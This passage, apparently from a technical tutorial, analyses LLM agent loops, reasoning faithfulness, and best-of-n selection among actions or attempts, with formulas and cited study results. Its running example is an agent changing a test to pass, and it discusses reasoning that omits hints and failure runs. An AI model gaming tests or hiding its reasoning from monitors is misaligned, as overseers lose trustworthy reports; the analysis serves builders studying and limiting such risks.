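The researchers then asked six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. As the number of possible orderings grew, all six eventually found a smaller share of them. In an arithmetic puzzle, a smaller model, QwQ-32B, alternated between two failed attempts about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. These models are now old, and the study required them to write their reasoning in a fixed format, which may have made the task harder.

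Models may also search without branching at individual steps, unlike a textbook tree search. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examined the reasoning of several models on a mathematics problem. One of them tried a complete solution and, if that failed, started on a different one.

More recent evidence suggests a regular order, at least on small problems. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) asked four open models to assign five values to five items in puzzles with two, four or six correct solutions. Each model repeatedly returned one particular solution, and that solution was often the same across models. The models' answers resembled those of a search that starts with the most constrained item, tries values in the order the prompt lists them, and stops at the first complete solution.

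Hou and Tang tested this rule on new puzzles where it and a search through the items in name order predicted different answers. For the three main models, 42% to 48% of answers matched the rule and 11% to 16% matched name order. Reversing the order in which the prompt introduced the values raised the share of the solution the rule now predicted by 38 to 42 percentage points. When the researchers added facts that left only one solution, the models found it 95% to 100% of the time on average, even if they rarely gave it otherwise.

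The two studies are compatible, because a model can find its first solution in a regular way and still be bad at finding all of them. This suggests that the order of files or options in an agent's prompt could affect which plan the model chooses. The models' answers match those of an ordered search, but this doesn't establish that the models carry out such a search internally.

#### Does the written reasoning show the options?

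In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the choices of gpt-oss-20b as it reasoned about how to move through a small grid, collect a key and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text contained an explicit decision, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Much of the later discussion of alternatives therefore came after the choice had settled.

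The text still influenced the choice. Adding a sentence saying that the second-choice move was correct made the model switch to it every time if the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7. The model switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

How much a model's written reasoning reveals seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read two larger models' final answers from their activations well before a monitor could infer them from the text, especially on easy recall questions. On hard questions they found more genuine reasoning. A model's text changed course almost only in responses where its internal state also shifted sharply. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise cites evidence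 that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

Omissions are a bigger problem for anyone who wants a list of the options a model considered. A common test puts a hint in the prompt and checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a result in which reasoning models did so less than 20% of the time. A model may also consider options without writing any text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons without words, and found that it settled on one answer and then abandoned it for another in 32% of cases. If an agent's reasoning mentions changing the test, that is good evidence that the agent considered doing so, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that it didn't.

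### When to use the plain loop, and how it fails

The plain loop suits tasks where each action returns useful information and the agent can undo its mistakes. It is also a sensible default when the builder has no selector that judges actions better than the model does, since a poor selector uses extra compute and can make the choice worse. More elaborate search doesn't always help. DeepSeek tried tree search while developing its reasoning model R1 and reported no success with it. A builder can estimate how much selection might help by running the plain loop several times on each task and comparing pass@1 with pass@k.

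The loop is a poor choice when a single action could do serious and permanent harm, because the scaffold has no step for stopping that action before it runs.

The easiest failure to recognize in a log is a repeated command, where the agent runs the same command again without having changed anything and gets the same output. A scaffold can detect this by comparing each command and the state of the files with those from earlier turns. It should allow reasonable repetition, such as checking on a slow process. Choosing among several sampled actions per turn can also reduce looping.

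Some loops are harder to spot because the commands differ. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 95 failed runs, mostly from multi-agent systems. When an agent or its supervisor noticed a loop, the new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the loop came back in another form.

An agent commits early when it settles on a diagnosis in the first few turns and bases every later action on it. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. A language model annotated the runs and no human checked its consistency, so the exact counts are uncertain.

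The paper also describes a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations in its record showed the mistake. Readers can look for this pattern in a log by checking whether the thought after each surprising result mentions the surprise.

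Running the agent again may not reveal that its answer is wrong. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran a ReAct agent ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions. On 21 of the 94 questions they could analyze, at least 60% of the runs gave the same answer, but no more than 20% were correct. The similarity of the model's internal states across runs didn't distinguish these questions from the ones it answered correctly. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy didn't improve its accuracy.

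## Drawing several candidates and keeping the best

Best-of-n lets an agent compare plans before it runs one. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Send the model the same prompt n times with the same sampling settings, which gives n independent draws from the proposal distribution.
2. Have the selector give each candidate a proxy score.
3. Execute the candidate with the highest score, picking at random if several tie.

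The mathematics is the same whether a candidate is one action or a whole attempt at the task.

### What selection does to probabilities

A plan with probability p is among the n candidates with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. How often the agent executes it then depends on where the selector ranks it. Suppose the selector has a fixed ranking without ties. Let F(y) be the total probability of plan y and all the plans ranked below it, and let G(y) be the total for the plans below it alone. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that best-of-n executes y with probability

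F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ

The probability that all n draws are y or worse is F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n are worse than y gives the probability that y is the best candidate.

In the running example, suppose the selector ranks fixing the fault above rewriting the module, and rewriting the module above rerunning the command. It might rank changing the test below all three, or above them, perhaps because it also rewards short patches.

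| Plan | One draw | n = 8, test change ranked last | n = 8, test change ranked first | n = 100, test change ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and fix the fault | 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.919 | 0.366 |
| Rewrite the module | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.003 | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Rerun the command | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Change the test | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.077 | 0.634 |

With eight draws, changing the test is among the candidates 7.7% of the time under either selector. If the selector ranks it first, the agent executes it every time it appears. If the selector ranks it last, the agent executes it only when all eight draws propose it, which has probability 0.01⁸, or 10⁻¹⁶. With 100 draws, changing the test is among the candidates 63% of the time, and an agent whose selector ranks it first fixes the fault less often than an agent with no selector.

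No real system would achieve 10⁻¹⁶, because selectors make mistakes. If a selector that normally ranks the test change last puts it first one time in a thousand, the agent executes it about 0.008% of the time. That rate is still far below 1%, but it depends almost entirely on how often the selector makes mistakes.

The result changes when candidates tie. If the proxy score is just whether the test passes, choosing at random among the passing candidates keeps the model's 50-to-1 odds of proposing the fix rather than the test change, so the agent changes the test about 2% of the time however many candidates it draws. An agent that keeps drawing until one candidate passes, which Beirami's group calls rewind-and-repeat, also changes the test about 2% of the time, after about two draws on average. In this example, a pass-or-fail selector roughly doubles the risk, while a selector that ranks the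 shortcut above the fix multiplies it by nearly eight.

### No plan becomes more than n times as likely

For any selector at all, best-of-n executes a plan with at most n times the plan's original probability. To execute the plan, the agent must have drawn it at least once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Each draw produces the plan with probability p, so

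P(agent executes the plan) ≤ P(draw 1 is the plan) + … + P(draw n is the plan) = np

The same proof works for any group of plans, such as all the ways of tampering with a test. When np is small, the bound is nearly exact for a plan that the selector ranks first. In the example, the bound is 8% and the true value is 7.7%.

With n candidates, a selector that ranks a plan last cuts its probability from p to pⁿ, while one that ranks it first raises its probability at most n-fold. In a single choice, a good selector can therefore suppress a bad plan much more strongly than a bad selector can promote it. An agent that selects at every turn faces the possible n-fold increase again each time.

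The bound lets a builder use a measurement of the model to limit how often the agent will execute a given plan. If the model samples a plan with a probability of one in a million, a best-of-100 agent executes it at most once in 10,000 choices, even with the worst possible selector. However, such a small probability is hard to establish. If the plan never appears in 100 test samples, its probability could still be as high as 3%, and a best-of-8 agent could then execute it about 22% of the time.

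*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the n-times bound to limit how much a selector's mistakes can matter. Suppose a selector misjudges 0.5% of comparisons between two ordinary outputs of the model. If one of the two is instead the winner of a best-of-8 selection, the error rate can be at most eight times as high, or 4%.

A proposed variant limits the increase separately from the number of draws. The agent draws N candidates and picks at random among the best N/M, rounded up, so no plan becomes more than M times as likely. With the bad selector, an agent that draws 100 candidates and picks from the best ten would change the test about 10% of the time, compared with 63% under ordinary best-of-100. The variant still needs a sensible choice of M, and it loses some of the benefit when only one or two candidates are good.

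The n-times bound also limits what best-of-n can achieve. Raising a one-in-a-thousand plan to a probability of one half takes at least 500 draws, and in fact takes 693 even with a perfect selector. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a partial converse. Suppose a better agent gives no output more than M times the probability the model gives it. Once n is at least M, the expected quality of best-of-n falls short of that agent's by no more than a constant times

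R exp(−n/M) + √(n ε²)

where R is the highest possible quality score and ε² is the selector's mean squared error on the model's ordinary outputs. More draws shrink the exponential term but enlarge the error term, so with an imperfect selector true quality can decline when n is large.

### Why a small KL divergence is weak reassurance

A common summary of how far best-of-n moves an agent from its model is the KL divergence. If the model proposes plan y with probability p(y) and the agent executes it with probability q(y), the divergence is

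KL = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

with natural logarithms, which give an answer in nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that for best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 1.20 nats at n = 8 and 3.62 at n = 100.

The formula comes from treating each plan as a stretch of the line from 0 to 1. Each stretch is as long as the plan's probability, and the plans stand in order of score. Sampling once from the model picks a random point v on the line. Best-of-n picks n random points and keeps the one furthest to the right, which has probability density n vⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between these two ways of picking a point is

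∫₀¹ n vⁿ⁻¹ log(n vⁿ⁻¹) dv = log n − (n − 1)/n

Grouping the points into plans can only lower the divergence, so this is an upper limit.

Many earlier papers had used the formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues disprove this with a model that has two equally likely outputs. For this model, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. This is usually true of long replies compared word for word, but not of plans, which often repeat. In the running example with eight draws, the formula gives 1.20 nats, but the divergence between plans is about 0.7 nats.

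Beirami and colleagues suggest that the bound may help risk-management teams by guaranteeing that a system does not drift too far from a safe model. This is reasonable for the system's typical behavior, since the bound grows only with the logarithm of n, but it gives little assurance about any one rare plan.

In the running example with n = 8, the selector that ranks the test change first produces a KL divergence of 0.70 nats, and the selector that ranks it last produces 0.67. In both cases, most of the divergence comes from executing the honest fix more often. A builder who saw only these numbers would think the two agents were about equally close to the model, but the first changes the test in 7.7% of its choices and the second almost never does.

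KL divergence weights each plan by how often the agent executes it, so a plan that stays fairly rare contributes little even if it has become several times as likely. If a one-in-10,000 plan becomes eight times as likely, it adds less than 0.002 nats to the divergence. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a small overall change can concentrate probability on an exploit that was already close to the model's ordinary behavior.

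In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has five possible outputs, and the highest-scoring one has a probability of only 10⁻⁴. With 100 draws, the divergence from the model's original distribution is about 1.4 nats, nearly all of it from favoring the second-best output. The top output is almost 100 times as likely as before, but is still selected only 1% of the time. At around 10,000 draws, it is selected most of the time, and the divergence rises sharply. A plateau in the divergence therefore doesn't show that further draws are harmless.

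For a rare plan, the KL bound is also much looser than the n-times bound. A divergence limit of 1.20 nats alone would allow a one-in-10,000 plan to rise to about 18%, while the n-times bound with eight draws limits it to 0.08%. A builder worried about a particular plan should therefore estimate its probability under the model and multiply by n.

### Measured coverage

The same arithmetic that exposes an agent to rare bad plans gives it access to rare good ones. To measure coverage at k attempts, one could run k attempts on each task and check for a success, but a single such run gives a noisy estimate. The usual method is to draw a larger number N, count the C successes, and calculate how often a random set of k of those attempts would contain at least one:

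pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k of the N − C failures) / (number of ways to choose k of all N attempts)

With two successes in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Averaging this over tasks gives the coverage of the whole benchmark.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage over as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, working through the Moatless Tools scaffold, solved 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite in one attempt. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one succeeded on 56% of the issues, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. None of the Pythia models tested solved any of those problems in 10,000 attempts.

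Repeated attempts could also be cheaper than a better model. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These models and prices are long out of date, and an agent that already solves most tasks on the first attempt has less to gain from more attempts. Coverage also depends on how reliable the checker is. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same patch, so a wrong patch could occasionally pass by luck. The results were similar when they left those problems out.

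On competition problems from the MATH dataset, drawing more attempts raised coverage much more than it raised the accuracy of the selected answers. Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000, and coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They selected answers by majority voting and with a trained scoring model, and the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

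Those experiments counted finished attempts, while *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) measured the coverage of single actions. Its agent controls a simulated household robot and chooses one action per turn, such as going to the table or picking up an apple. The researchers sampled several candidate actions from a 3-billion-parameter model, and OpenAI's o3 judged whether at least one was correct. The last column shows what the coverage would have been if every situation had the same success rate, with that rate chosen to match the result for two candidates.

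| Candidates | At least one correct action | If every situation were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 79.4% | 89.8% |
| 10 | 89.4% | 99.7% |

Ten candidates usually include a correct action, but the chance of including one grows much more slowly with the number of candidates than it would if every candidate in every situation had the same chance of being correct. A model judged which actions were correct, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Having a correct action among the candidates didn't guarantee that the agent would complete more tasks. With 16 candidates per turn, a selector trained for the task raised the share of tasks completed from 65% to 71%, but the share was 64% when the same model selected without that training.

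The extra delay was modest because the candidates can be generated and scored in parallel. Sampling a single action took 3 seconds. Sampling 16 candidates and checking each five times took 8 seconds, although it needed 96 model calls instead of one.

### Why average coverage rises slowly

Coverage in the robot study rises slowly because some situations are much harder than others. For a single task with success rate p, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially. When p is 0.5, each further draw halves this probability. The average over many tasks falls more slowly, because the easy tasks are soon solved and the remaining failures are mostly on hard ones.

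Suppose a benchmark's tasks have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate is 0.5, but the average probability of failing n times is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

After ten attempts, 9% of these tasks are still unsolved, whereas a single task with p = 0.5 would have about a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved. After 100 attempts, the figures are 1% and about 10⁻³⁰. Each task's failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, n, but the average failure rate follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to a fixed power of n.

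Other spreads of difficulty give other powers. After n attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/n. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is c p^(b−1), for constants b and c, the average failure rate for large n is approximately

∫₀^∞ c p^(b−1) e^(−np) dp = c Γ(b) n^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which here is just a constant. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a study of how to spend a fixed sampling budget, gives this short derivation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that, under mild conditions, the connection also runs the other way, so a power law in average coverage implies this pattern of very hard tasks. They checked the explanation on Pythia models attempting 128 MATH problems. Failure on each problem fell exponentially, while the average followed a power law.

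The value of b determines how quickly extra attempts stop being worthwhile. Halving the failure rate of a single task takes a fixed number of further draws. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that under a power law, halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many draws in total. This is twice as many when b is 1 and 16 times as many when b is 0.25. If the model has no chance of solving some tasks, coverage levels off below 100%.

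Bay and Yearick show that putting a benchmark's average success rate s into 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ gives an upper bound on pass@n, which is exact only if all tasks are equally hard. The bound can be very loose. Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent eight times on each task. Its average pass@1 was 68%, for which the formula gives a pass@8 of 99.99%, but the actual pass@8 was 81%.

Dependence between draws on the same task seems to explain little of this gap. Bay and Yearick analyzed five sessions in which a small model attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times each. Each problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions. They found a correlation between attempts of 0.40 across the benchmark, but only about 0.0007 after accounting for each problem's difficulty.

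The same arithmetic applies to bad plans. If an agent proposes changing the test in 1% of draws on average, that could mean a 1% chance on every task, or a 50% chance on 2% of tasks and no chance on the rest. With eight draws, at least one candidate would change the test on 7.7% of tasks in the first case and 2% in the second. But on that 2% of tasks, the bad plan would almost always be among the candidates, so a builder needs to estimate its probability for each task.

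Coverage beyond the number of attempts made is harder to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the tasks' single-attempt success rates and use it to calculate coverage at higher numbers of attempts. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error that came from fitting a line to the coverage curve. But the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per task only partly determine coverage at larger k, even with unlimited tasks. For example, a task with a success rate of zero and one with a rate of 0.001 will both almost always fail all of their first eight attempts. With 5,000 attempts, the second has a 99% chance of at least one success, while the first still has no chance.

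## Choosing among single actions or among finished attempts

An agent can use best-of-n to choose among single actions or among finished attempts. In per-turn selection, the model proposes n actions at each turn, the selector picks one, and the scaffold runs it and discards the rest. In whole-attempt selection, the agent makes n separate attempts at the task and the selector picks one of the results.

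### What the selector sees and what its choice affects

In whole-attempt selection, every action still comes straight from the proposal distribution, so selection doesn't change how the agent behaves during an attempt. The selector can read each attempt's full record, including errors and test results, before it chooses. This method requires n copies of the environment, such as n containers that hold the same project. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, point out that an agent working directly on a user's computer has no obvious way to get those copies. Even with copies, if the attempts have effects outside them, such as sending emails or writing to a shared database, the effects of all n attempts remain, whichever one the selector picks.

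Per-turn selection needs only one environment. The chosen action and its result join the record, so each choice changes the prompt at every later turn. But the selector has to judge each action before it runs. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate a stronger model's choices between commands, then had a third model review the cases where the two still disagreed. Of the disagreements that the third model judged to be clear mistakes by the small model, 67.4% were about what a command would do or whether it could run.

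### How far selection can move an agent

The probability of a trajectory τ with T turns is the product of the probabilities of its actions, π(a_t | c_t), and of the results that the environment returns. Whole-attempt selection treats τ as one candidate, so the n-times bound on best-of-n applies once:

P_whole(τ) ≤ n × P(τ)

In per-turn selection the bound applies at every turn. Each action becomes at most n times as likely, given the record before it, and the environment responds as it did before. Multiplying over the turns gives

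P_turn(τ) ≤ nᵀ × P(τ)

Some of the agents that Bhandari's group tested chose among eight candidates per turn and averaged about 34 turns. For a trajectory of that length, the limits are 8 for selection among whole attempts and 8³⁴, or about 5 × 10³⁰, for selection at each turn.

Suppose a task requires 20 correct decisions, and the model gets each one right half the time. A single attempt succeeds about once in a million. With eight attempts and a perfect selector, the success rate is still below one in 100,000. With eight candidates per turn and a perfect selector, each decision is correct with probability 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, and the attempt succeeds 92% of the time. Both methods sample 160 actions. The example overstates the advantage of per-turn selection, since real agents can often correct a wrong decision later, and a perfect selector is much harder to build for single actions than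 for finished work.

The KL divergence also adds up over turns. The divergence between two distributions over trajectories is the sum of the expected divergences at each turn, so selecting at every turn can produce a divergence of at most T × (log n − (n − 1)/n), where T is now the average number of turns. With eight candidates and 34 turns, this upper limit is about 41 nats, compared with 1.2 nats for choosing among eight finished attempts.

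For bad plans, the difference between the two methods depends on how many unlikely steps the plan needs. The table shows an example using the agent that has a 1% chance of changing the test at each of 40 turns. It gives the probability that the agent delivers a result with a changed test, assuming the selectors apply their preferences without error.

| Method | Selector always avoids the change | Selector always prefers it |
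|---|---|---|
| No selection | 33% | 33% |
| Best of 8 attempts | 0.014% | 96% |
| Best of 8 actions per turn | below 10⁻¹² % | 96% |

With the bad selector, per-turn selection and selection among finished attempts do equally badly. Each agent samples 320 actions, and one test change among them is enough to make either method fail. With the good selector, per-turn selection is far safer, because the agent changes the test only if all eight candidates in the same turn propose it.

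The methods also differ in how likely they make a bad plan that takes several unlikely steps. If a shortcut needs five steps in a row, each with a probability of 1%, the model alone completes the sequence once in 10 billion tries. Choosing among eight finished attempts raises that to at most 8 in 10 billion. Choosing among eight candidates at each turn, with a selector that favors each step of the shortcut, raises it to about 3 in a million. A measurement of how rarely the model alone completes a long harmful sequence is therefore much less reliable once a builder adds per-turn selection.

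### Selection at every turn in practice

Bhandari and colleagues tested per-turn selection on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They ran mini-SWE-agent four times on each task. Either K2-Horizon (375 billion parameters) or Qwen3.6 (35 billion) proposed the actions, and either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash selected among them. Both selectors do better on this benchmark than the models that proposed the actions.

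At each turn the selector received the task, the full record and the candidate actions, but not the reasoning behind those actions. Its instructions were to choose the candidate most likely to make correct, genuine progress, and to penalize repeating an action that had already failed or finishing too early. The selector returned the number of its choice and a short rationale.

The pass rates below combine the two selectors.

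| Model proposing actions | Candidates per turn | Attempts passed | Average turns | Output tokens, relative to no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 69.5 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 64.9 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40–41 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |

Two candidates per turn gave about the same results as one. Going from four to eight helped in only one of the four pairings, when Kimi-K3 selected for Qwen3.6 and passes rose from 189 to 207 out of 356 attempts. Passes for the same model went from 187 to 186 when DeepSeek selected. K2-Horizon had nine fewer passes in 712 attempts with eight candidates than with four, which could easily be chance.

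The weaker model gained more, and the two models improved in different ways. With eight candidates, K2-Horizon ran out of context in 0.1% of attempts, down from 4.2% without selection. Qwen3.6 submitted a wrong solution in 34.6% of attempts, down from 44.9%, but it hit the eight-hour time limit in 4.4%, up from 2.0%, because sampling and selecting take time.

Because the runs were shorter, K2-Horizon generated only 2.7 times as many tokens with four candidates per turn as with one. The selector's output accounts for the rest of the increase. These figures exclude the selector's input, which includes the whole record at every turn, so the total computation is higher. The experiment also did not compare this method with selection among whole attempts, and an agent could have made three to eight ordinary attempts with the same number of output tokens.

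#### Which actions the selector prefers

Bhandari and colleagues sorted the commands into eight kinds by pattern matching, then compared how often each kind appeared among the selector's picks with how often it would have appeared if the scaffold had picked at random from the same candidates. Comparing the actions of a selecting agent with those of an ordinary one would have mixed the selector's preferences with changes in what the model proposed, because the two agents soon have different records and so receive different proposals.

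The selectors favored actions that edit a file, test the latest edit, run a check or install a package. They picked fewer actions that only read or inspect files, and fewer replies that the scaffold could not run. They also picked fewer repeated commands, though this difference was not statistically significant for K2-Horizon. The chosen actions had longer commands, often several chained together, so the agents took fewer turns partly because they did more in each one.

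In one task, the agent had to write a program that behaved identically to a compiled one. K2-Horizon failed all four ordinary attempts and never wrote the required file. In the attempt with selection, it had worked out the algorithm by turn 47, but six of its eight candidate actions would have kept analyzing the compiled program. Kimi-K3 picked the one that drafted the new program, and the attempt passed.

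The same preference can cause failures. Qwen3.6 passed a data-merging task in all four ordinary attempts. In one attempt with selection, five of the eight candidates wrote a script with the required field names but didn't run it. Kimi-K3 instead picked a candidate that wrote and ran a script with the wrong names. The agent then checked the output against the same wrong names, the selector approved the submission, and the attempt failed.

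The researchers also used a language model to look for 28 kinds of bad behavior in 360 attempts at 36 of the harder tasks. Without selection, it found looping in 24% of K2-Horizon's attempts and 42% of Qwen3.6's. Selection reduced these shares by 14 to 18 percentage points. It also reduced the average number of bad behaviors in failed attempts, from 3.9 to 2.7 for K2-Horizon and from 8.9 to 6.8 for Qwen3.6.

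There are two reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also one of the selectors, so it may have favored its own choices. The 36 tasks were also limited to tasks where K2-Horizon had failed at least one ordinary attempt, which makes its ordinary attempts look worse than they typically are. The comparison with random picks has neither problem. A separate audit found that the higher pass rates did not come from shortcuts.

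### When per-turn selection improves an agent

A selector can make mistakes and still help. Bhandari and colleagues derive a condition for this from standard results in reinforcement learning. Let Q(s, a) be the probability that the agent completes the task if it takes action a in situation s and then continues without selection. Let V(s) be the average of Q over the model's own proposals, which is the agent's chance of success from s without any selection. Two quantities then describe a choice among n candidates:

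g(s) = expected highest Q among the candidates − V(s)

ε(s) = expected highest Q among the candidates − expected Q of the one selected

The gain from a perfect selector is g, and ε is what the actual selector loses through its mistakes. For a task that always ends, the effect of selection on the success rate is

success with selection − success without = expected sum over turns of (g(s_t) − ε(s_t))

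where the turns are those of the agent with selection. The paper's version also includes a discount factor, which gives less weight to rewards that arrive later.

The proof adds up g − ε over all the turns. At each turn, g − ε is the expected value of Q(s, a) − V(s) for the selected action, or how much that action raises the chance of success. Once the action has run, the value V of the new situation equals, on average, the Q of the action just taken, so the intermediate terms in the sum cancel. This leaves the final outcome, 1 or 0, minus the chance of success at the start.

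In the running example, suppose the agent eventually succeeds with probability 0.9 after finding and fixing the fault, 0.5 after rewriting the module and 0 after changing the test. Rerunning the command leaves the agent where it was, so its chance of success after that plan equals the average, 0.78. A perfect choice among four candidates raises the chance to 0.89, so g is about 0.11. The selector improves the agent at this turn if its mistakes lower the chance of success by less than 0.11 on average. A selector that picks at random loses exactly g, which leaves the chance at 0.78.

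The condition is an average over all the situations the agent reaches, so a selector can do harm in some of them and still raise the overall success rate. Nobody measured g or ε in these experiments, so the theorem explains how an imperfect selector can help but doesn't predict whether a particular one will.

Kang and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much ε matters. A model with 9 billion parameters proposed eight actions per turn on TerminalBench-Lite, another set of command-line tasks. It passed 50.0% of attempts without selection and 51.0% when it selected among the actions itself. When GPT-5.6 Sol selected from the same kind of list, the pass rate was 68.0%. Useful actions were evidently among the candidates, but the small model mostly failed to pick them.

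### Training a critic to look one step ahead

A builder can train a model, called a critic, to estimate Q directly instead of asking a language model to compare actions. Choosing the candidate with the highest estimated Q is called one-step lookahead. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) tested this on coding agents in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*. These agents often work in Docker containers, whose running state is hard to save and restore. Replaying the earlier commands in a new container is slow and may not lead to the same state. One-step lookahead avoids this problem because it never returns to an earlier state.

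The researchers collected 80,000 trajectories from coding tasks and labeled each 1 if it solved the task and 0 if it didn't. They trained a 70-billion-parameter critic to predict the outcome from the record and the proposed action. The final outcome alone is a noisy training target, because a good action can come before an unrelated failure. Mixing the outcome with the critic's own estimates for later turns worked better than using either alone.

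The agent's performance also depended on how much the critic discounted distant success. With heavy discounting, the agent tended to skip steps that help only later, such as reproducing the reported bug or running tests. It did best when the critic gave almost full weight to success at the end.

The same critic can choose among finished attempts by scoring the last action of each. This allowed a direct comparison of the two methods with two agents on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One agent used a version of Qwen2.5-72B that the researchers had trained further, and the other used GPT-4o.

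| Method | Qwen-based agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| Best of 4 actions per turn | 26.8% | 27.2% |
| Best of 5 attempts | 27.2% | 34.0% |
| Both together | 36.5% | 40.0% |

Combining the methods about doubled the success rate. The critic was not trained on trajectories from GPT-4o, which may be why per-turn selection helped that agent less. The Qwen-based agent solved 40.8% of all 500 tasks with eight candidates per turn and fifteen attempts, restarting any attempt that ended without a submission. That was a record for open models at the time but is far below current scores.

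The benefit of more candidates per turn stopped growing at eight, while the benefit of more attempts was still growing at the largest number tested. Zainullina and colleagues attribute the first limit to the critic's limited ability to tell actions apart. They also found that lookahead raised the critic's scores for attempts that later failed, which suggests that the agent was partly selecting for the critic's errors. They recommend retraining the critic on such attempts.

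### Comparing the two methods at similar cost

Kang and colleagues made a similar comparison with three sizes of model, each of which acted as its own selector.

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion | Runs of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 38.8% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 1 |
| Best of 3 attempts | 34.7% | 55.1% | 73.5% | 3 |
| Best of 8 actions per turn | 41.5% | 54.8% | 73.1% | 1 |
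| Both together | 39.8% | 61.2% | 77.6% | 3 |

For the two larger models, choosing among eight candidate actions per turn helped about as much as choosing among three full attempts, and needed one environment instead of three. Using both methods together gave these models roughly the sum of the separate gains, as in Zainullina's study. The smallest model chose so badly among its finished attempts that it did worse than with a single attempt.

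The researchers then trained the 9-billion-parameter selector on GPT-5.6 Sol's choices. Per-turn selection alone now reached 57.1%, the same as the best of five attempts, with about a third of the tokens. Adding a choice among three attempts raised this to 66.3%, compared with 59.2% for the best of seven ordinary attempts, and still used fewer tokens.

Choosing among finished attempts worked better on another kind of task. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. The agent answered 55.8% of the questions correctly without selection, 58.8% with a choice among four candidates at each step, and 63.0% with a choice among four finished attempts. On the 26 hardest questions, per-step selection did better, at 38.5% compared with 30.8% for finished attempts, but that is a difference of only two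 answers.

Neither method is clearly better in general. Per-turn selection makes sense when the agent has only one environment or when mistakes are hard to undo, provided the selector can judge an action from its description. Whole-attempt selection makes sense when tests or other results make finished work much easier to judge than single steps.

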